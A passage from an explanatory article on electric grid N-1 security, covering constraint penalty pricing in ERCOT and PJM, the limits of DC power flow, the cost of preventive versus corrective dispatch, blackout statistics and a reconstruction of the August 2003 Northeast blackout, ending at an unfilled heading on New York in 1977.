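A worksheet in ERCOT's *NPRR Comments* (2025) applies the formula to the grid that covers most of Texas. At 6:55 a.m. on February 19, 2025, the system-wide price was about $495 per megawatt-hour. For one location, a contingency constraint with a shadow price of $3,500 and a shift factor of 0.00397 lowered the local price by about $13.90. Another constraint with the same shadow price and a shift factor of −0.00324 raised it by about $11.34. Two unrelated constraints would rarely have exactly the same shadow price by chance, which suggests that both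 prices had reached a cap.

### When breaking a limit has a price

A limit that the software may never break can leave the dispatch problem with no solution. Suppose the generator at bus 3 could produce only 50 MW. The outage constraint would still limit the cheap generator to 240 MW, so the two could supply only 290 MW of the 300 MW load. The operator would have to cut off customers, find supply elsewhere or accept that the grid was not secure.

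Market software often handles this by attaching a penalty price to each megawatt above a limit. With a penalty of $2,000, the solution in this example takes 250 MW from bus 1 and 50 MW from bus 3. If line 1-3 tripped, line 1-2 would be 10 MW above its emergency rating, so the calculation adds $20,000 an hour to the cost of this dispatch. No generator incurs that cost, but the penalty affects what customers pay. One more megawatt of demand at bus 3 would require another megawatt of cheap generation, at $20, and add another megawatt of excess, at $2,000, so the price there would rise to $2,020.

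A penalty also allows the solver to break a limit that it could have kept. Suppose an operator can relieve a line only by switching to generation that costs $100 more per megawatt-hour, and each megawatt switched reduces the flow on the line by just 0.04 MW. Relieving the line by one megawatt then costs $100 ÷ 0.04 = $2,500 an hour. If the penalty is $2,000, the solver will accept the overload. The penalty therefore limits how much the solver will spend to satisfy the N-1 rule, but the legal duty to satisfy the rule is separate.

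PJM operates the grid in all or part of 13 states and the District of Columbia. Its tariff, *Transmission Constraint Penalty Factors*, sets a default real-time penalty of $2,000 per megawatt-hour for exceeding a transmission limit. The default is $1,000 for limits that PJM manages jointly with a neighboring operator. It is $30,000 when PJM schedules the next day's generation, so the solver will use much more expensive generation to avoid an overload. A separate calculation for day-ahead prices uses $2,000. PJM may raise a penalty if the available generators cannot relieve the line for less, or lower it so that an expensive generator that gives little relief does not set the price.

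A grid operator may also change a penalty so that the software can find a solution. On January 27, 2026, PJM (2026) announced that it was cutting the day-ahead scheduling penalty to $2,000 for six constraints because they made it hard to reach valid market solutions. Similar notices since November 2022 cover another 17 constraints. These changes reduce the day-ahead penalty for planning an overload to one-fifteenth of its previous level. They do not change how much power the equipment can carry, so operators may have to resolve the overload the next day with whatever generation is then available.

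The Texas utility commission has to approve both the method for capping shadow prices and the dollar value of each cap, according to ERCOT's *Methodology for Setting Maximum Shadow Prices for Network and Power Balance Constraints* (2025).

PJM's solver now often violates constraints and incurs the penalties. The *Market Monitor Report* (2026) from Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, counted 22,551 violations in the first half of 2026, up from 11,972 a year earlier. A constraint violated in several market intervals counts once for each interval. The penalties accounted for $14.75 of an average real-time price of $72.54 per megawatt-hour, or about 20 percent, up from about 10 percent a year earlier.

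PJM's grid was not necessarily outside the N-1 rule each of the 22,551 times the dispatch software recorded a violation. PJM often sets the limit in the software below the line's actual rating, typically by 5 percent, and the software records a violation when the flow exceeds that lower limit. PJM had reduced the limit in 95 percent of the violations on 500 kV equipment and 74 percent of those on 230 kV equipment. The monitor objects to this practice because it triggers penalty prices before a line reaches its rating. The report also sorts violations by voltage, without separating limits on present flows from limits on flows after a failure. The figures are therefore better evidence of what the penalties do to prices than of how often the grid was insecure.

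### What the linear model leaves out

DC power flow has no variables for voltage magnitude or reactive power, so the dispatch calculation cannot show whether either will be adequate. According to Holzer, Elbert and colleagues (2024) in *GO Competition Challenge 3*, operators compensate by installing equipment that supplies reactive power, requiring particular generators to run in situations that engineers have studied in advance, and setting line limits conservatively. Automatic controls then keep voltages within range in real time. If generators and other devices reach their reactive power limits, those controls stop working, which can damage equipment or cause a cascade. Holzer and colleagues expect advance studies to become less adequate as wind, solar and flexible demand make operating conditions more varied.

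The outage formula also omits voltage, so it can predict acceptable power flows on the remaining lines after a line trips even when voltage at the receiving end would collapse. Voltage and stability therefore enter the dispatch calculation only through transfer limits that engineers derive from separate studies.

A real grid cannot exactly match even the flows in the DC solution. *Quantifying the Cost of Restoring AC Feasibility for Approximate Optimal Power Flow* (Johnson and Shin, 2026) cites Kyri Baker's proof that, under mild assumptions, no solution to the DC problem satisfies the full AC equations. Operators therefore have to adjust the dispatch before using it. Johnson and Shin estimated the smallest adjustment that would work on a standard collection of test grids. They fixed every generator's output at its DC value, then released more and more generators until the AC equations had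 a solution that served all the load. On average, they had to release generators with 15.6 percent of total capacity, and the resulting dispatch cost 1.10 percent more than one optimized with the AC equations from the start.

The method searches for the best repair, so an operator's actual adjustments could cost more. But the test used a DC model without losses, while operators often include an estimate of them, which should bring the initial dispatch closer to a workable one. The test also left out contingencies, so it measures the cost of approximating the intact grid but doesn't measure the error in the N-1 constraints.

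### How close is the full AC problem to practical use?

Computers can now solve the AC problem for a very large intact grid in seconds. Johnson and Shin report that a network of 78,484 buses takes about 16 seconds on a graphics processor and about 390 seconds on a conventional processor. *HPC-Enabled Generator Importance Assessment for RTO-Scale Resource Adequacy Planning* (2026) reports about 34 seconds per scenario for a test grid of 70,000 buses. PJM's network has about 25,000 buses. These solvers find a local optimum, meaning a dispatch that no small change would improve. Because the AC problem is not convex, a cheaper dispatch might exist.

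Adding contingencies makes the problem much larger. In the linear model, each outage adds only inequalities on flows that the software can already predict. In the AC model, each outage needs its own copy of the voltages and power flow equations for the whole grid. The model also has to represent how automatic controls respond. For instance, a generator may hold its local voltage steady until it runs out of reactive power, after which the voltage drifts. Such switches in behavior are difficult for solvers to handle.

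The US Department of Energy's research agency, ARPA-E, ran the Grid Optimization Competition to speed up progress on these problems. Twenty-seven teams took part in the first challenge (Aravena, Molzahn and colleagues, 2022, *Recent Developments in Security-Constrained AC Optimal Power Flow*), which was to find a secure AC dispatch for a single moment. According to *Alternating Methods for Large-Scale AC Optimal Power Flow with Unit Commitment* (2025), the second challenge added decisions about starting fast generators, and the third required a schedule covering many periods, with full decisions on which generators to run.

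The final event of the third challenge used 669 scenarios on networks of up to 23,643 buses. Most teams first used a simplified network to choose which generators to run, then solved the AC equations for their outputs. Holzer and colleagues found that in the best solution to each scenario, penalties for overloads after an outage were generally small, reaching about 1 percent of the objective in a few cases. Measuring them against the objective makes them look small, because it includes the value of all the electricity that customers receive, which is far greater than the cost of generating it. The organizers modeled the intact grid with the AC equations but simplified the outages, checking flows after a line outage with a model of real power only. To guard against low voltage after a failure, they required the teams to hold reserves of reactive power.

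In *An Augmented Lagrangian Method on GPU for Security-Constrained AC Optimal Power Flow*, Pacaud, Nurkanović and colleagues (2025) kept the AC equations for the outages too. For a grid of 500 buses with 256 contingencies, a problem with almost a million variables, their solver took less than three minutes on a graphics processor. An established commercial solver took more than three hours on a conventional processor. But the new solver did not converge reliably on larger cases, and Pacaud and colleagues still describe the problem as an open challenge. The calculation includes a copy of each bus for every contingency, so a grid of PJM's size with 1,000 contingencies would need about 200 times as many copies as the 500-bus test.

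Screening outages one at a time is easier because the dispatch stays fixed while the software checks each failure. On a conventional processor, one solver averaged 2.5 seconds per line outage for a 2,000-bus grid and 14.1 seconds for a 2,869-bus grid. At 2.5 seconds each, 1,000 outages would take about 42 minutes on one machine, although an operator could divide the work among many machines.

Other researchers are trying to approximate AC solutions faster with neural networks. *De-risking solutions to optimization problems* (2026) notes that energy markets still rely on the DC formulation, even though the AC equations describe the physics better.

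## What does the margin cost, and how much can be left to action after a failure?

In the three-bus case, the security rule raised the cost of supplying 300 MW from $6,000 to $8,400 an hour. Hajiesmaili, Cai and Mallada (2017), in *Understanding the Inefficiency of Security-Constrained Economic Dispatch*, call the ratio of the cost with the rule to the cost without it the "price of security". Here it is 1.4, and a ratio of 1 would mean that security added no cost. An operator can lower the ratio by relying on quick action after a failure instead of paying for a safer dispatch beforehand, but security then depends on that action working.

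### Worst cases on small grids

Hajiesmaili and colleagues worked out the ratio exactly for two buses joined by two lines. In their example, each line can carry 100 MW, all the demand is at one end, and power costs twice as much there as at the other. An operator who ignored outages could import 200 MW, but the rule limits imports to 100 MW. If demand is 100 MW or less, the rule adds no cost. At 200 MW it raises the total cost by half, which is the worst case. Beyond that, the extra cost in dollars stays the same, but the ratio falls, reaching 1.25 at 300 MW, because the expensive generator has to supply the added demand with or without the rule.

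The highest possible ratio for this layout is

1 + (expensive cost ÷ cheap cost − 1) × (1 − secure import ÷ import without the rule)

With ten equal lines instead of two, the same arithmetic would give a worst ratio of only 1.1.

The study also included a five-bus test grid with randomly generated demand patterns. With all the demand on the expensive side, the rule cost nothing up to 200 MW, and the ratio peaked at 1.47 at about 400 MW. It rose to 1.75 when the grid was simplified to resemble the two-bus case. These results are for small grids under unfavorable demand, so they do not indicate a typical cost. The two-bus model also does not allow lines a higher rating after an outage, which makes the rule look more expensive. But the study covers only line failures, so it leaves out the cost of reserve.

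### Redispatch bills and investment plans

In Germany, the wholesale market ignores most transmission limits inside the country, and system operators then pay power stations to change their schedules until the grid is N-1 secure. *Towards Stochastic (N-1)-Secure Redispatch* (Molodchyk, Drögehorn and colleagues, 2025) reports that this redispatch cost €2.9 billion in 2024. That figure overstates the cost of the N-1 rule, because some lines would be overloaded without redispatch even if nothing ever failed.

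The rule accounts for most of the limits that shape dispatch in the United States. Lee and Sun (2025), in *Contingency-Aware Nodal Optimal Power Investments with High Temporal Resolution*, found that contingencies caused 86 percent of the transmission constraints in PJM's day-ahead market in July 2024, 93 percent in California's and 98 percent in Texas's. These are shares of the number of constraints, and the shares of the cost could differ. If an operator dropped the outage limits, flows would rise until they reached the limits of the intact grid, so some of the cost would remain.

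Lee and Sun also estimated what the rule costs when planners can add equipment to meet it. They modeled a year of hourly operation on a 1,493-bus version of the western US grid and chose the cheapest new generators, batteries and line upgrades. A plan that ignored contingencies appeared to cost $17.1 billion a year, about 3 percent less than one that included them. The difference is far smaller than the 40 or 50 percent in the small dispatch examples, partly because a planner can add capacity where an outage would cause trouble.

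Once the model enforced the N-1 rule, the plan that ignored contingencies cost 43 percent more than the plan designed for the rule, even after further line upgrades. About 90 percent of that excess comes from two assumed prices: $10,000 for each megawatt-hour of lost load, and $2,000 for each megawatt-hour by which flows would exceed a limit after a contingency. The second price is a penalty for breaking the rule itself, so it can't help show that the rule is worth having. Without that penalty, the excess would be about 24 percent, and some of the lost load may have occurred only because the model cut off customers to avoid it. The result is therefore stronger evidence that adding security late is expensive than that security is worth its cost.

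### Room for a data center

The margin also limits how much new demand a grid can accept. Wan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Security Modeling Fidelity on Hyperscale Data Center Hosting Capacity Assessment*, took a 24-bus test grid on a peak day and calculated the largest constant load that each bus could take, one bus at a time. They repeated the calculation under four sets of rules:

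| Rules in the model | Average room for new load (MW) |
|---|---|
| Line limits, with every generator running | 628 |
| Line limits, and a choice of which generators run | 630 |
| The same, with reserve to cover the largest running generator | 532 |
| The same, with any one of 37 line or transformer outages | 444 |

The outage limits removed 88 MW, about 17 percent of the room left after reserve. But the N-1 criterion also requires covering the loss of a generator, and the two requirements together reduced the average from 630 to 444 MW, or by about 30 percent.

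Individual buses differed widely from the averages. Eight well-connected buses could each take 722 MW with or without the outage limits. That figure is the grid's total generating capacity minus the 400 MW reserve and the existing peak demand. A bus with two lines and no local generation could take 46 MW without the outage limits and about 1 MW with them.

The model maximizes load regardless of generating cost and leaves out voltage, so the actual room for load could be smaller. It also rules out cutting off any customer after an outage, so a data center that agreed to disconnect when a line failed might get a larger connection than calculated here.

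### Waiting until something fails

Wan and colleagues let generators change their output for ten minutes after each outage. Their model is therefore one of corrective security, which accepts a short overload after a failure because a planned action will remove it in time. Preventive security requires every limit to hold after the failure even if nobody acts.

Alcir Monticelli, Mario Pereira and Sergio Granville published the standard corrective formulation in 1987. It has one dispatch for the intact grid and another for each contingency:

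- Minimize the cost of the present dispatch, p₀.
- Keep p₀ within every limit of the intact grid.
- For each contingency k, find a dispatch pₖ that is within every limit of the grid that remains.
- Keep the difference between pₖ and p₀, for each generator, within what it can change in the time allowed.

If the allowed change is zero, the problem becomes preventive. Allowing more change can only widen the choice of p₀, so the corrective dispatch never costs more than the preventive one. The three researchers split the problem to solve it. The software chooses p₀, then checks for each contingency whether the generators could reach a safe dispatch in time. If they could not, the check produces a new linear constraint on p₀, and the software chooses p₀ again with that constraint added.

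Wan and colleagues use a version that limits the flows only after generators have moved, and nothing restricts the flows during the ten minutes before that. An operator also has to know that the overloaded line will stay in service for those ten minutes.

In the three-bus case, suppose every line can carry 300 MW for 15 minutes, and the operator can shift 60 MW of generation from bus 1 to bus 3 in 10 minutes. The operator can then run the $6,000 dispatch and save $2,400 an hour. If line 1-3 fails, the flow on line 1-2 jumps from 100 to 300 MW. Shifting the generation lowers it to 240 MW, the line's emergency rating, five minutes before the 15-minute limit.

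The preventive dispatch in this example also depends on some action after a failure, because it allows 240 MW on a line whose normal rating is 200 MW. The operator would have to reduce that flow before the time limit on the emergency rating ran out. The corrective dispatch requires a larger change and leaves less time to make it.

Operators mostly run preventive dispatch, although corrective dispatch is cheaper. Li and Hedman (2018) attribute this to concern about reliability. Hajiesmaili and colleagues also point to the more complex sensing, communication and control that fast correction needs.

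A correction that works in the calculation can fall short in practice, as PJM's experience with reserve shows. When PJM called on reserve on March 1, 2026, the assigned units delivered 71 percent of the required amount, according to PJM's *System Operations Report* (2026). In an event on July 22, 2025, about 80 percent of assigned reserve responded. PJM's market monitor found that modeling issues were the largest cause of that shortfall, according to RTO Insider's *PJM Monitor Presents Spin Event Performance*. If only 71 percent of the 60 MW shift arrived in the three-bus case, line 1-2 would still carry about 257 MW after ten minutes, 17 MW above its emergency rating. At that rate, the operator would need about 85 MW of promised response to get 60. Two events are too few to set a reliable discount for promised response.

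Operators can also sometimes relieve an overload by opening a different line, which pushes power away from the overloaded equipment. Li and Hedman propose a way to include this in dispatch. For each dangerous outage, the software searches for a switching action that would reduce the overload. If it finds one, it raises the limit that the dispatch calculation uses for that outage. In earlier studies they cite, choosing which lines to keep in service cut generation costs on a 118-bus test grid by 25 percent, or by 15 percent when the grid also had to meet the N-1 rule. Those studies used the DC approximation, and Li and Hedman note that nobody had checked the solutions against the full AC equations.

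### Between one failure and the next

Even a strictly preventive operator relies on corrective action after the first failure. The N-1-1 tests that planners run assume that someone will adjust the grid between the two losses.

If line 1-3 fails in the three-bus case and stays out, the cheap generator has only one path left. The operator must cut its output to the 200 MW normal rating, which raises the cost of supply to $10,000 an hour. If either remaining line then fails, the load loses 200 MW at once. To be secure again, the operator needs 200 MW of fast reserve at bus 3 or must reduce the import further.

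To survive the loss of any two lines at once without taking any action, the operator would have to supply all 300 MW from bus 3, at $18,000 an hour all year. The N-1-1 approach costs $8,400 an hour in ordinary hours and rises to $10,000 an hour, plus the cost of reserve, only while a line is out.

That saving depends on the second failure coming late enough. If the three lines have one failure a year between them, and failures are random and independent, the chance that one of the other two fails within 30 minutes of the first is about 1 in 26,000. But a storm that disabled the first line is probably still overhead, so the real chance may be much higher. The contingency lists only partly allow for this, by including some failures with a common cause.

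### Actions faster than an operator

If line 1-2 could carry 300 MW for only two minutes, a ten-minute shift would be too slow. The grid's owners might instead install an automatic scheme that detects when line 1-3 opens, then cuts 60 MW of generation at bus 1 and disconnects 60 MW of customer demand at bus 3 within about a second. In North America these are called remedial action schemes.

A scheme of this kind can fail to act when it should, or act when nothing is wrong. NERC's standard for these schemes, PRC-012, covers both errors. Unless a scheme has limited impact, the grid must still perform acceptably if one component of the scheme fails, or if a faulty component triggers it by mistake.

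Most grids also have automatic load shedding as a last defense. It activated in Spain in April 2025 but did not prevent a national blackout.

### How PJM plans to cut off customers

PJM regularly uses a slower form of planned load shedding. When a listed failure would overload a line or transformer, and PJM has run out of other ways to prevent this, it issues a post-contingency local load relief warning. The equipment's owner then has to be ready to cut off enough customers if the failure happens, but nobody loses power before then.

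The number of warnings varies with the season. PJM's summary for November 2025 lists 13 in the first three weeks of the month, and its April 2026 summary lists 26 by April 27. The May summary lists 59, the June summary 72 and the August summary 26, each missing the last few days of the month. The highest count was in July, when PJM (2026) issued 104.

PJM compiled its detailed list for July when the count stood at 102. In that list, 47 of the warnings began on July 2 and 3, during hot weather. For 40 of those, PJM recorded that no generation or switching was available, which left load shedding as the only remedy. About half concerned equipment in the zone of Dominion, Virginia's main utility. The list includes at least nine separate warnings for one line there, so the monthly totals overstate the number of weak points.

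These warnings mean that PJM often leaves part of the N-1 rule to action after a failure, frequently by disconnecting customers. The amounts can be small. RTO Insider's *PJM Operating Committee Briefs* (2025) reported that operators in Baltimore cut off 20 MW for about half an hour after equipment failed at a substation in August 2025. At $10,000 per megawatt-hour, the loss is about $100,000. A preventive dispatch that cost $2,400 an hour would exceed that in less than two days. If a failure can do no more harm than this, planning to shed load afterward is often cheaper.

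For some lesser equipment, the owner makes that choice. Under a manual that PJM (2018) was then revising, the owner of a line outside PJM's congestion management could either pay for redispatch before any failure or accept a load relief warning. The owner pays for redispatch immediately, but customers bear much of the cost of an interruption, so the owner may not choose the option that is cheapest overall.

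The time available depends on how far the flow exceeds the equipment's ratings. PJM (2025), in its emergency operations manual, sets these limits for a flow that has actually risen too high:

| Flow on the equipment | Time to remove the overload |
|---|---|
| Above the long-term emergency rating | Typically 30 minutes to 2 hours |
| Above the short-term emergency rating | 15 minutes |
| Above the load dump rating, the highest of the three | 5 minutes |

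If generation or switching cannot remove the overload in time, PJM orders the owner to shed load.

A large enough overload might trip the equipment before anyone could act. When a simulated failure would push the flow to 115 percent of the load dump rating, PJM's operators also simulate losing the overloaded equipment. If that would push other equipment above 115 percent, they remove it from the simulation too, and continue for up to five pieces of equipment. If the overloads stop spreading, PJM treats the problem as local and takes no further action in advance. If they keep spreading, or the calculation finds no solution, PJM orders load shedding before anything has failed, unless everyone agrees that the collapse would stay within one pocket of customers.

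PJM recently added another step for large customers. Before it reduces voltage or orders load shedding, PJM can direct them to be ready to switch to their own backup generators within 15 minutes, according to the American Public Power Association. PJM warned on July 2 and July 3, 2026, that it might need to use this procedure.

### When is prevention worth $2,400 an hour?

Suppose one of the lines in the three-bus case fails once a year, and a failed correction causes $12 million of damage, the equivalent of losing the whole 300 MW load for four hours at $10,000 per megawatt-hour. Even if every correction failed, the expected loss would be $12 million a year, or about $1,370 an hour. The preventive dispatch avoids that loss but costs an extra $2,400 an hour, or $21 million a year.

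Prevention is worthwhile if

line failures per year × share of corrections that fail × damage from each > yearly cost of prevention

With one line failure a year, the answer depends heavily on the damage:

| Damage from a failed correction | Roughly equivalent to losing | Share of corrections that must fail for prevention to break even |
|---|---|---|
| $12 million | 300 MW for 4 hours | Prevention never breaks even |
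| $21 million | 300 MW for 7 hours | 100% |
| $210 million | 3,000 MW for 7 hours | 10% |
| $1 billion | 10,000 MW for 10 hours | 2.1% |

In this example, a local blackout of a few hours does not justify the preventive dispatch. If the failure could spread across a region, prevention would be the better choice even with corrections that worked 97 times out of 100.

The calculation assumes the same load and risk in every hour, but both vary. When demand at bus 3 is 240 MW or less, the cheap generator can supply all of it securely, so prevention costs nothing. In a thunderstorm, a line might be ten times as likely to fail as on average. With $12 million of damage and no successful corrections, the expected loss would then be $13,700 an hour, well above the cost of preventive dispatch. An operator who could estimate the risk hour by hour would switch between the two approaches. New York does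 a simple version of this by running certain lines more cautiously when thunderstorms approach.

### A fixed list or an estimate of risk?

Critics of the N-1 rule argue that it ignores how likely each failure is and how much harm it would cause. If the lines in the three-bus case failed once a century instead of once a year, the expected loss from the $12 million blackout would be at most $14 an hour, but the rule would still require the operator to spend $2,400 to prevent it. The rule also requires no spending on failures that are not on the list, however much damage they could cause.

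The GARPUR project, which the EU funded from 2013 to 2017, brought system operators and researchers together to design a replacement. Under its approach, the operator chooses the actions that minimize the cost of running the grid plus the expected cost of interruptions to customers, while keeping the probability of an unacceptable outcome below a set ceiling. The operator may leave contingencies out of the calculation only while the total risk from the omitted ones is below a threshold. The set of failures an operator guards against would therefore grow in a storm and shrink in calm weather.

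Defenders of the fixed rule reply that it is auditable. A regulator can take the list and the state of the grid at a given moment, repeat the simulation and see whether the operator complied. No one has to agree on the probability of a rare event. Under a risk-based rule, the regulator would have to judge whether the operator's estimates were reasonable, and an operator under pressure to cut costs would have a reason to prefer low estimates.

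The last row of the table shows how hard those estimates can be to check. With $1 billion of damage, the corrective dispatch is better if 1 percent of corrections fail, and the preventive dispatch is better if 4 percent do. At one line failure a year, an operator would wait an average of 100 years for a failed correction in the first case and 25 years in the second. An operator could not tell the two rates apart from experience on one grid soon enough for the answer to be useful. Operators can pool their records to estimate how often lines fail, but large cascades are rare, and each depends on the particular grid.

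The fixed rule still requires some of these judgments. Someone had to decide that losing two circuits on one tower was credible and that losing an entire power station was not. European lists of failures already change with the weather, and PJM's test for a spreading overload separates failures by consequence, although it assigns no probabilities.

The critics' case is strongest for local overloads, where records give a fair idea of how often equipment fails and the damage has a clear upper limit. It is weaker for failures that could spread, because both the probability and the damage are largely guesses, and a small error in either can reverse the result. A fixed rule can waste money in those cases too, but it prevents an optimistic estimate from removing the margin. European operators have kept the N-1 criterion and now report every two years on their progress toward probabilistic assessment.

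Molodchyk and colleagues, some of whom work for the German system operator 50Hertz, apply probability to a different part of the problem. Their method keeps the outage of every line as a constraint. It replaces single forecasts of wind and solar output with probability distributions, and calculates how widely the flow on each line could vary. The average flow plus a chosen number of standard deviations must stay within the line's limit. Today, operators cover forecast errors with fixed margins and adjust the schedule by hand when actual flows differ from the forecast. An operator could adopt the method without estimating how often lines fail or how far a blackout would spread. The operator could also check the forecast distributions against the weather every day.

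## Have large blackouts become rarer, and were the grids inside the rule when they failed?

Most failures on a large grid leave every customer with power. NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* (2025) gives hourly rates, by cause, for unplanned incidents that disconnect high-voltage lines or transformers in North America, and these add up to about 0.7 an hour, or 17 a day. In 2024, only six transmission events unrelated to weather cut off enough customers to meet NERC's reporting criteria, and their median loss was 86 MW.

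### About 6,100 incidents a year

At that rate, the continent has about 6,100 incidents a year. Weather, lightning and fire start about a third of them. Of the remaining 4,100 or so, roughly one in 700 led to a reportable loss of supply. This ratio is a rough guide, because NERC uses different criteria for the two counts and the count of supply losses omits smaller ones. The ratio also excludes storms, which do some of the worst damage. Hurricane Helene caused 431 transmission outages in the fall of 2024.

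Some grid equipment is always out of service. In 2024, circuits above 200 kV were out 0.28 percent of the time, not counting planned work. If the same rate applied to all 30,014 circuits above 100 kV, about 84 would be out at any moment. Maintenance takes out many more. The US government's *Electric Power Annual 2010 Data Tables* (2011) lists 10,642 planned outages of alternating-current circuits in one year, against 3,477 automatic ones. The N in N-1 therefore rarely means the complete grid, and each outage changes which further failures could cause trouble.

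Power stations also fail without warning. In 2024, NERC analyzed 145 frequency disturbances on North America's four separate grids. None lowered the frequency to the level at which relays start cutting off customers. The closest, in the West, stayed about a third of a hertz above it. NERC requires each grid to be able to absorb a loss of supply based mainly on its two largest potential losses, which is stricter than N-1. From 2020 to 2024, the largest actual loss reached 50 percent of the required amount in the eastern grid and in Texas, 88 percent in the West and 96 percent in Québec.

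In 2024, operators ordered customers cut off because of a power shortage for only 26 minutes, after a generator in the West tripped and the units called on to replace it also failed. Such double failures may become more common. The forced outage rate of conventional generators, which measures how much breakdowns reduce their availability, rose to 9.2 percent in 2025 from a usual 7 to 8 percent, according to the American Public Power Association.

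Grids routinely survive single failures, but we can't tell from these counts how often they survived because of the N-1 rule. Many lines carry so little power that losing one would harm nobody under any dispatch. Several failures can also happen together. The *Indicator Dashboard Report Q4 2025* from WECC, which oversees reliability in the western grid, counted 14 events with three or more outages in a single quarter.

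### No decline from 1984 to 2006

In *Large blackouts in North America* (2009), Hines, Apt and Talukdar used NERC's records for 1984 to 2006 and found that large blackouts in the United States had not become less frequent. These blackouts were more common during the busiest hours of the day, in late summer and in midwinter. Storms accounted for most of the seasonal pattern, since the risk from other causes was nearly constant through the year.

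The study ends just before NERC's standards became enforceable in 2007, so it cannot show whether fines helped.

A change in reporting could also hide a real decline in blackouts. In the 1990s, the federal government extended its outage reporting requirement to municipal utilities and cooperatives, which raised the number of companies covered from about 50 to about 200. This matters less for the largest blackouts, which are hard to overlook.

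NERC's recent figures are more encouraging. *Grid Reliable and Resilient in 2024* (2025) describes transmission outages as becoming shorter and less severe, with faster restoration. But the underlying comparisons mostly cover five years and consist largely of ordinary outages, which a grid can get better at handling without becoming less prone to a rare, large cascade.

### Why a quiet record proves little

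Hines and colleagues also found strong support for a power law in the sizes of blackouts. In its simplest form, a power law gives the chance that a blackout exceeds size S as

P(size > S) = (S₀ ÷ S)^α

where S₀ is the smallest size that the law covers and α measures how quickly large blackouts become rare. If α is 1, a blackout ten times as large is one-tenth as likely. With S₀ at 1,000 MW, one blackout in ten would exceed 10,000 MW. If the sizes instead followed an exponential distribution with an average of 1,000 MW, only about one in 22,000 would be that large. Statisticians say that a distribution like the power law has a heavy tail. One proposed explanation for the heavy tail in blackouts is that grids drift toward their limits over time.

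The tail matters because risk depends on both how often blackouts happen and how much harm they do. With α at 1 and harm proportional to size, blackouts between 1,000 and 10,000 MW do as much total harm as those between 10,000 and 100,000 MW. If larger blackouts also take longer to repair, the larger group does more harm. *North American Blackout Time Series Statistics and Implications for Blackout Risk*, a later analysis of NERC's data, concluded that large blackouts pose a greater risk than medium ones. It also found that the average size of a blackout varies greatly from year to year.

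A single event can therefore dominate the record. The 2003 blackout cut off 61,800 MW of demand, while the median transmission event in NERC's recent count cut off 90 MW. It would take almost 700 events of that median size to equal the 2003 loss, which is more than a century's worth at six a year.

Bad days follow a similar pattern. NERC scores each day by combining lost generation, transmission and customer demand, and the average day in recent years scored about 1.3 to 1.5. The worst day from 2020 to 2024 was February 15, 2021, when extreme cold hit Texas and neighboring regions. It scored 26.1, twice the score of the next day, the second worst, and more than six times that of the tenth worst. Records starting that March would omit both days and so greatly understate how bad a day can get.

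The number of large blackouts is hard to interpret too. If very large cascades happened at random, once every 12 years on average, the chance of a 20-year period with none would be about 19 percent. If a new rule halved that rate, the chance would be 43 percent, so twenty quiet years would be only slight evidence that the rule worked. To detect a halving by the usual statistical standard, a researcher would need about 290 years of records before the change and another 290 after it.

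Extrapolating to larger blackouts is also risky. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Blackout Threat Unmitigated a Decade After the Northeast Went Dark*, Hines and colleagues estimated that a blackout with a 1 percent chance of happening each year would be three times the size of the one in 2003. That would be about 185,000 MW. The estimate assumes that the power law holds well beyond any blackout in the North American record, but a real grid is finite and may split into parts before a cascade crosses it.

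The statistics can't show whether the rule works, but investigations of individual blackouts can at least establish whether a grid met the criterion when it failed.

### August 14, 2003

The northeastern blackout of 2003 is one of the most thoroughly reconstructed. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) describes a model of the eastern grid with more than 43,000 buses, which investigators matched to measurements at more than 1,500 points. They simulated over 800 contingencies from the grid's state at 3:05 p.m., and none pushed line loading or voltage past its limits.

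Less than a minute later, the 345 kV Harding-Chamberlin line in northern Ohio hit a tree and tripped. The grid survived the loss, which was one of the contingencies the investigators had tested. But two of the others would now have pushed several lines above their emergency ratings, so the grid was no longer N-1 secure. FirstEnergy, the local utility, had 30 minutes to make it secure again.

FirstEnergy's operators did not know that the line was out. Their alarm software had stalled shortly after 2:14 p.m. and had no way to alert them that it had stopped working. The server that ran it failed at 2:41. The system automatically moved the stalled program to a backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. Computer staff restarted the main server at 3:08 and believed they had fixed the problem, but they did not check with the control room, where the alarms were still frozen. The operators first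 told the computer staff about the alarms at 3:42.

Without alarms, the operators assumed that nothing important had changed. A neighboring utility, American Electric Power, called at 2:32 about a line that had briefly tripped, but FirstEnergy's operator had no record of the trip and dismissed the report. The control center was still receiving raw data, but the operators would have had to search through many screens to notice a change, and a screen sometimes took up to 59 seconds to refresh.

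With working alarms, the operators would have known that a line had tripped, but not what the next failure would do. Predicting that takes a contingency analysis, which FirstEnergy did not routinely run. It did not run one when Eastlake 5, a 597 MW generator near Cleveland, shut down at 1:31 p.m. When the investigators repeated their simulation with Eastlake 5 available, all the overloads above emergency ratings disappeared, even with the Harding-Chamberlin line out.

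The Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), which oversaw reliability across the wider region, did have software for this analysis. But at about 12:15 p.m., its state estimator began producing large errors because it still counted a disconnected line as in service. An analyst corrected the mistake and got a valid contingency analysis at 1:07, but forgot to turn the automatic runs back on before going to lunch.

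MISO discovered this at about 2:40, but by then another line had tripped in southern Ohio, and the software had not registered that outage either. That outage contributed to the blackout only by preventing the state estimator from reaching a solution, since it had no significant effect on flows around Cleveland. MISO did not get another valid contingency analysis until 3:41.

By that time, trees had disabled two more of FirstEnergy's 345 kV lines, at 3:32 and 3:41. At about 3:46, the only remaining way to prevent the blackout was to cut off at least 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron, and even that might have been too late. Nobody tried it, and the lower-voltage lines failed in turn. At 4:06, the loss of another 345 kV line set off the cascade.

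NERC identified seven violations of its policies, including FirstEnergy's failure to return the grid to a secure state after losing the Harding-Chamberlin line. FirstEnergy's operators did not know they had anything to correct, so they had not chosen to forgo security because of its cost.

A more alert operator would still have had little time. The second line tripped about 26 minutes after the first, so even an operator who would have met the 30-minute deadline might not have finished by then. The two failures were also not independent, because FirstEnergy had let trees grow too tall along all three lines, and the heat and heavy load that afternoon put each of them at risk.

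The tree contacts also cast doubt on the finding that the grid was secure at 3:05. The three lines tripped while carrying no more than their emergency ratings, so the ratings in the simulation were too high for the lines' actual condition. As in 1965, a dispatch could have passed a test against the wrong limits and still been unsafe on the real grid.

The voltage margin was also small. If the Perry nuclear plant had tripped before 3:05, voltage at key points would have fallen to about 93 percent of normal. Another 150 MW of demand, about 2 percent of the load in the Cleveland-Akron area, could then have caused a collapse. The task force considered the grid technically secure but highly vulnerable, because some of the limits FirstEnergy used were inaccurate.

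### New York, 1977

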